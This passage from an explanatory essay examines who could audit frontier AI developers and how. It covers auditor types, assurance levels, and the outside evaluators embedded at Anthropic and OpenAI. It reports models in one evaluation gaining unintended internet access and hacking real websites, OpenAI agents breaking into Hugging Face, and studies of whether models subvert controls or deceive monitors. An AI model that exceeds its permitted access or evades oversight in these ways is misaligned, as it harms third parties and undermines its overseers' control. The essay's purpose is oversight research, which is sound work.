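Checking whether a developer follows its procedures is also more valuable when nobody can be sure of a model's motives. A developer that can't prove its model is harmless can limit the damage by restricting what the model can reach, recording what it does and stopping it when something goes wrong. Seth and Sankarapu treat such controls as a separate kind of protection. The controls work only if staff keep them running, which an auditor can check through logs, interviews and unannounced tests.

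Anthropic's experience suggests why such audits are worth doing. Thezvi describes an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. An auditor could have discovered that the test environment was connected to the internet without knowing the models' goals.

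## Who could inspect AI developers, and with what access?

An auditor can discover that a test environment has an internet connection only with permission to examine the environment and enough technical knowledge to recognise the problem. The auditor also needs auditing experience and independence from the company. Organisations with all four are hard to find.

### Comparing private reviewers

Homewood and colleagues rated six types of private firm that could review whether a developer follows its framework:

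| | Knowledge of AI | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
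| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. Evaluation firms, such as METR and Apollo Research, know the most about advanced models, but in 2025 they had no experience of compliance reviews. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have plenty of that experience, but they know little about such models and may decide that a market this small isn't worth the risk to their reputation. AI audit firms mostly examine companies that use AI, for example in hiring, rather than companies that build the largest models.

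Security auditors can test whether someone could steal a model's weights, but they are less used to judging how managers make decisions. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and legal privilege may protect what staff tell them. Privilege could encourage staff to speak openly, but a company could also use it to keep the findings from a regulator.

Homewood and colleagues suggest a Big Four accounting firm alone for a minimal review, and one working with an evaluation firm for a more ambitious review. The accountants could check whether the developer ran its tests on time, while the evaluators checked whether it ran them properly. But each firm may assume the other is handling a difficult point. Having a lead auditor sign the whole report could prevent this.

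Independence isn't among the five criteria, although Homewood and colleagues discuss conflicts of interest elsewhere. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company as its first "embedded" evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which partly addresses the doubt about consultants' knowledge of AI. But Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

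### Regulators and public AI institutes

Some public authorities can demand evidence from a company that doesn't want to provide it. The European Commission has this power over AI developers, and a state can seek documents through the courts. A lawsuit may uncover a great deal, but usually after something has gone wrong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and the attorney general called this one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

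These authorities also need people who can read training logs and test results. The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, by the Commission's count, but many of them work on research policy and industry support. New York's office is new, and developers will pay a share of its costs. In California and Illinois, the attorneys general and emergency agencies responsible for this work have many other duties.

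Public AI institutes have more of the technical knowledge. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, and an auditor with a checklist would probably have stopped there. CAISI then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

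A voluntary agreement doesn't give an institute the right to read a company's meeting minutes or interview its staff. One way to combine legal powers with technical expertise is Australia's plan, in which a regulator would have the powers and the national AI institute would give it technical help.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for private audits. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI, which is a much broader scope than the "catastrophic risk" in the American state laws. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best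 practice.

Because audits vary in depth, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
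| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Evidence on all relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to do without trust in the company | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

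Suppose a developer claims that it stopped training a dangerous model on 7 August. An auditor who must largely trust the company's information might read its log of training jobs. With the deeper access of AAL-2, the auditor could compare the log with records of how the company used its computers, and interview the engineers. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out training on machines the company had left off the log.

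For that, the auditor would need a complete account of the company's chips and what each was doing, based on measurements the company couldn't fake. This is probably one reason Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels beyond current technology and organisation. Refinery inspectors can at least walk round the unit and look for equipment that isn't on the company's list. Brundage and colleagues want governments, companies and philanthropists to fund research on the missing methods, and the leading developers to try them early.

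Auditors would see model internals, training processes, governance records and how computing power is allocated, with more access at higher audit levels. A few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

AI-written summaries are a weak point in this plan. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

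### Accrediting auditors and checking their work

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers of certificate and separate endorsements for particular specialities. A firm might, for instance, qualify to audit a developer's computer security but not its tests for biological weapons risks.

They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The US Congress created the board in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The AI version would be a non-profit that writes standards, subject to final government approval, and can withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. This would make it more independent than the Center for Offshore Safety, which accredits offshore auditors and belongs to the oil industry's trade association.

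The second body matters more than the certificates, because certificates did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop for a lenient firm. They also call for a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. They only urge people to explore alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

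Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that could be hired to do this auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The paper's argument for more auditing is therefore partly an argument for their own services, but they are also among the few people who have tried to do the work.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September.

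On 15 October, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. By early December, the two companies had made these arrangements:

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
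| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, and whether models behave as intended | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
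| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results about unreleased models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

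METR has the best terms of access, through its arrangement with Anthropic. Its six researchers there have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

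OpenAI's terms are tighter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

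Apollo can't freely publish even what approved staff tell it. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, though he welcomes it and approves of the evaluators. An OSHA inspector could use a similar statement from a refinery worker as evidence without the company's confirmation.

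Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI assessing, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). If Apollo sees only selected records and finds no such attempts, it cannot rule out attempts in the others.

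Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December, which it acknowledges is "not comparable" to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the team and can request redactions. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

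The findings therefore go to the companies, their boards and, after redaction, the public. No regulator appears to receive them directly. Most of the work also examines how models behave and whether safeguards catch them, so a developer could host several evaluators without anyone checking that it had finished its tests on time. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to a compliance review because it covers the company's practices.

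Limited access can still reveal problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### The case against outside audits

An audit takes staff time as well as fees. Managers must negotiate its terms, engineers must give interviews, and lawyers must supervise what the auditors read. Homewood and colleagues note that some of these demands are the same however narrow the review is, so they burden small companies most. Large developers can easily afford the fees, but an audit often takes time from the engineers who should be fixing a safeguard, because they can best explain it.

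Every outsider with access could leak a secret or lose a laptop. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting auditors, logging which files they open and keeping documents in a supervised room. They can also withhold information, but one person familiar with the talks between developers and evaluators told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. METR, for instance, can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, so it has to trust Anthropic on any safety claim that depends on the architecture.

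Auditors may also grow too close to the companies. METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, which removes the most obvious pressure, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that developers provide the access and computing credits its evaluations need. An evaluator may have little to evaluate without access to the leading models, so it could soften a report to keep that access, much as a paid auditor might to keep a fee. Apollo helped OpenAI test its methods for preventing deception and is now assessing whether OpenAI's models deceive. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused.

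The most serious objection is that an audit may reassure people more than its evidence justifies. A company could truthfully announce that four independent organisations had examined its safety work, even though one had six weeks and another was mainly helping the company's researchers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that auditors find real problems in the areas they reach, and that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

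Brundage and colleagues respond to this objection by proposing that each report state its scope, its assurance level and the conditions under which its conclusions remain valid. That would help careful readers, but most people will see only the headline. The objection is strongest against narrow audits with broad titles, and it is a reason to name them accurately. It is a weaker argument against auditing at all, because without audits the public would have only the company's word.

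### How far the comparison with older industries holds

Permanent on-site inspection is expensive for oil platforms but would be cheap for AI developers because there are so few of them. Placing six inspectors in each of a dozen companies would take 72 people, compared with the roughly 120 inspectors BSEE had for offshore oil and gas. If each inspector cost $400,000 a year, the total would be about $29 million. That is about 0.5 per cent of the companies' combined annual revenue, even if each company earned only $500 million.

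Hiring the 72 would be harder than paying them. Tom's Guide repeats an estimate from a documentary film that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety, compared with more than 20,000 who work on building human-level AI. The estimate is rough and may be much too low, but most of the experts clearly work for developers. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. The rule is sensible, but it excludes former employees who still own shares, even though former employees know best where to look for problems.

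Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners stationed by regulators in large banks. Krell objects that those examiners work in larger teams and that banks' processes have been examined for decades. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about the volume of documents is reasonable. Two inspectors can keep up with a nuclear plant partly because it runs the same reactors for decades. Bank examiners also have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

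AI developers change their products much faster than most older industries. OSHA took about six weeks to inspect a refinery. If a team had begun an inspection of that length at OpenAI on 7 August 2026, the day the company issued its warning about Astra, it would have been about two-thirds finished when OpenAI began releasing the model. An audit every three years, as in offshore oil, would miss whole generations of models.

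Brundage and colleagues suggest choosing how to check something based on how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, in periodic in-depth reviews. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor things that change daily and could, for example, raise an alarm whenever a test environment gained an internet connection. A finding would lapse when the facts it depended on changed.

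The short accident record is harder to work around, because nobody has data on AI comparable to OSHA's injury records. California alleges 80 incidents, which suggests that smaller failures may be common enough to count. Companies would first have to agree on a definition of an incident. Otherwise, the developer that searched its records most carefully would look the most dangerous.

Good practice is also unsettled. An American inspector can compare a refinery's relief valves with a published engineering standard, but no accepted standard specifies how hard testers must try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of outside evaluators' work, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. Such a standard helps readers judge the evaluator but doesn't define how safe the developer's practices have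 to be.

### Training and calibration methods to copy now

Much of what safety auditors learn doesn't depend on the industry. AI evaluators could already learn from railway or aviation auditors how to interview staff at different levels, trace a commitment from a document to the people who carry it out, and write findings that hold up when a company disputes them. They could sample at random from the log of all training jobs instead of from the company's list of completed safety tests. An experienced auditor could accompany them and rate their work, as SM ICG recommends for aviation inspectors.

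A calibration exercise would be cheap because it needs no access to a developer. The organisers could give 20 auditors the same invented file of test dates, access logs and interview notes, and ask each to record findings separately. The auditors would probably agree that a test finished three weeks late, but they might disagree about whether the company's security was "appropriate".

Joint visits, which helped food inspectors in King County, would also be possible now. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly study different subjects, so their results will reveal little about whether they would agree. The company could instead let two of them examine the same claim separately. Evaluators can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents inside four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) over the same month.

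Other methods need agreed criteria first. On the aviation scale, an auditor could already rate an AI developer's process for stopping dangerous training as Present or Operating. Before rating it Effective, auditors would have to agree on what result it should produce. Linking auditors' pay to rechecks, as in the Gujarat trial, would also require agreed criteria, except when auditors are checking plain facts such as dates and log entries.

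Accreditation has the same limit. An examiner could already test whether a candidate can draw a proper sample or spot a missing record. Writing a question about Anthropic's internal survey on automated research would be much harder, because Anthropic and METR disagreed about how much the survey showed. Examiners would have no agreed answer to mark against until evaluators settle how large such a survey must be and what it should ask.
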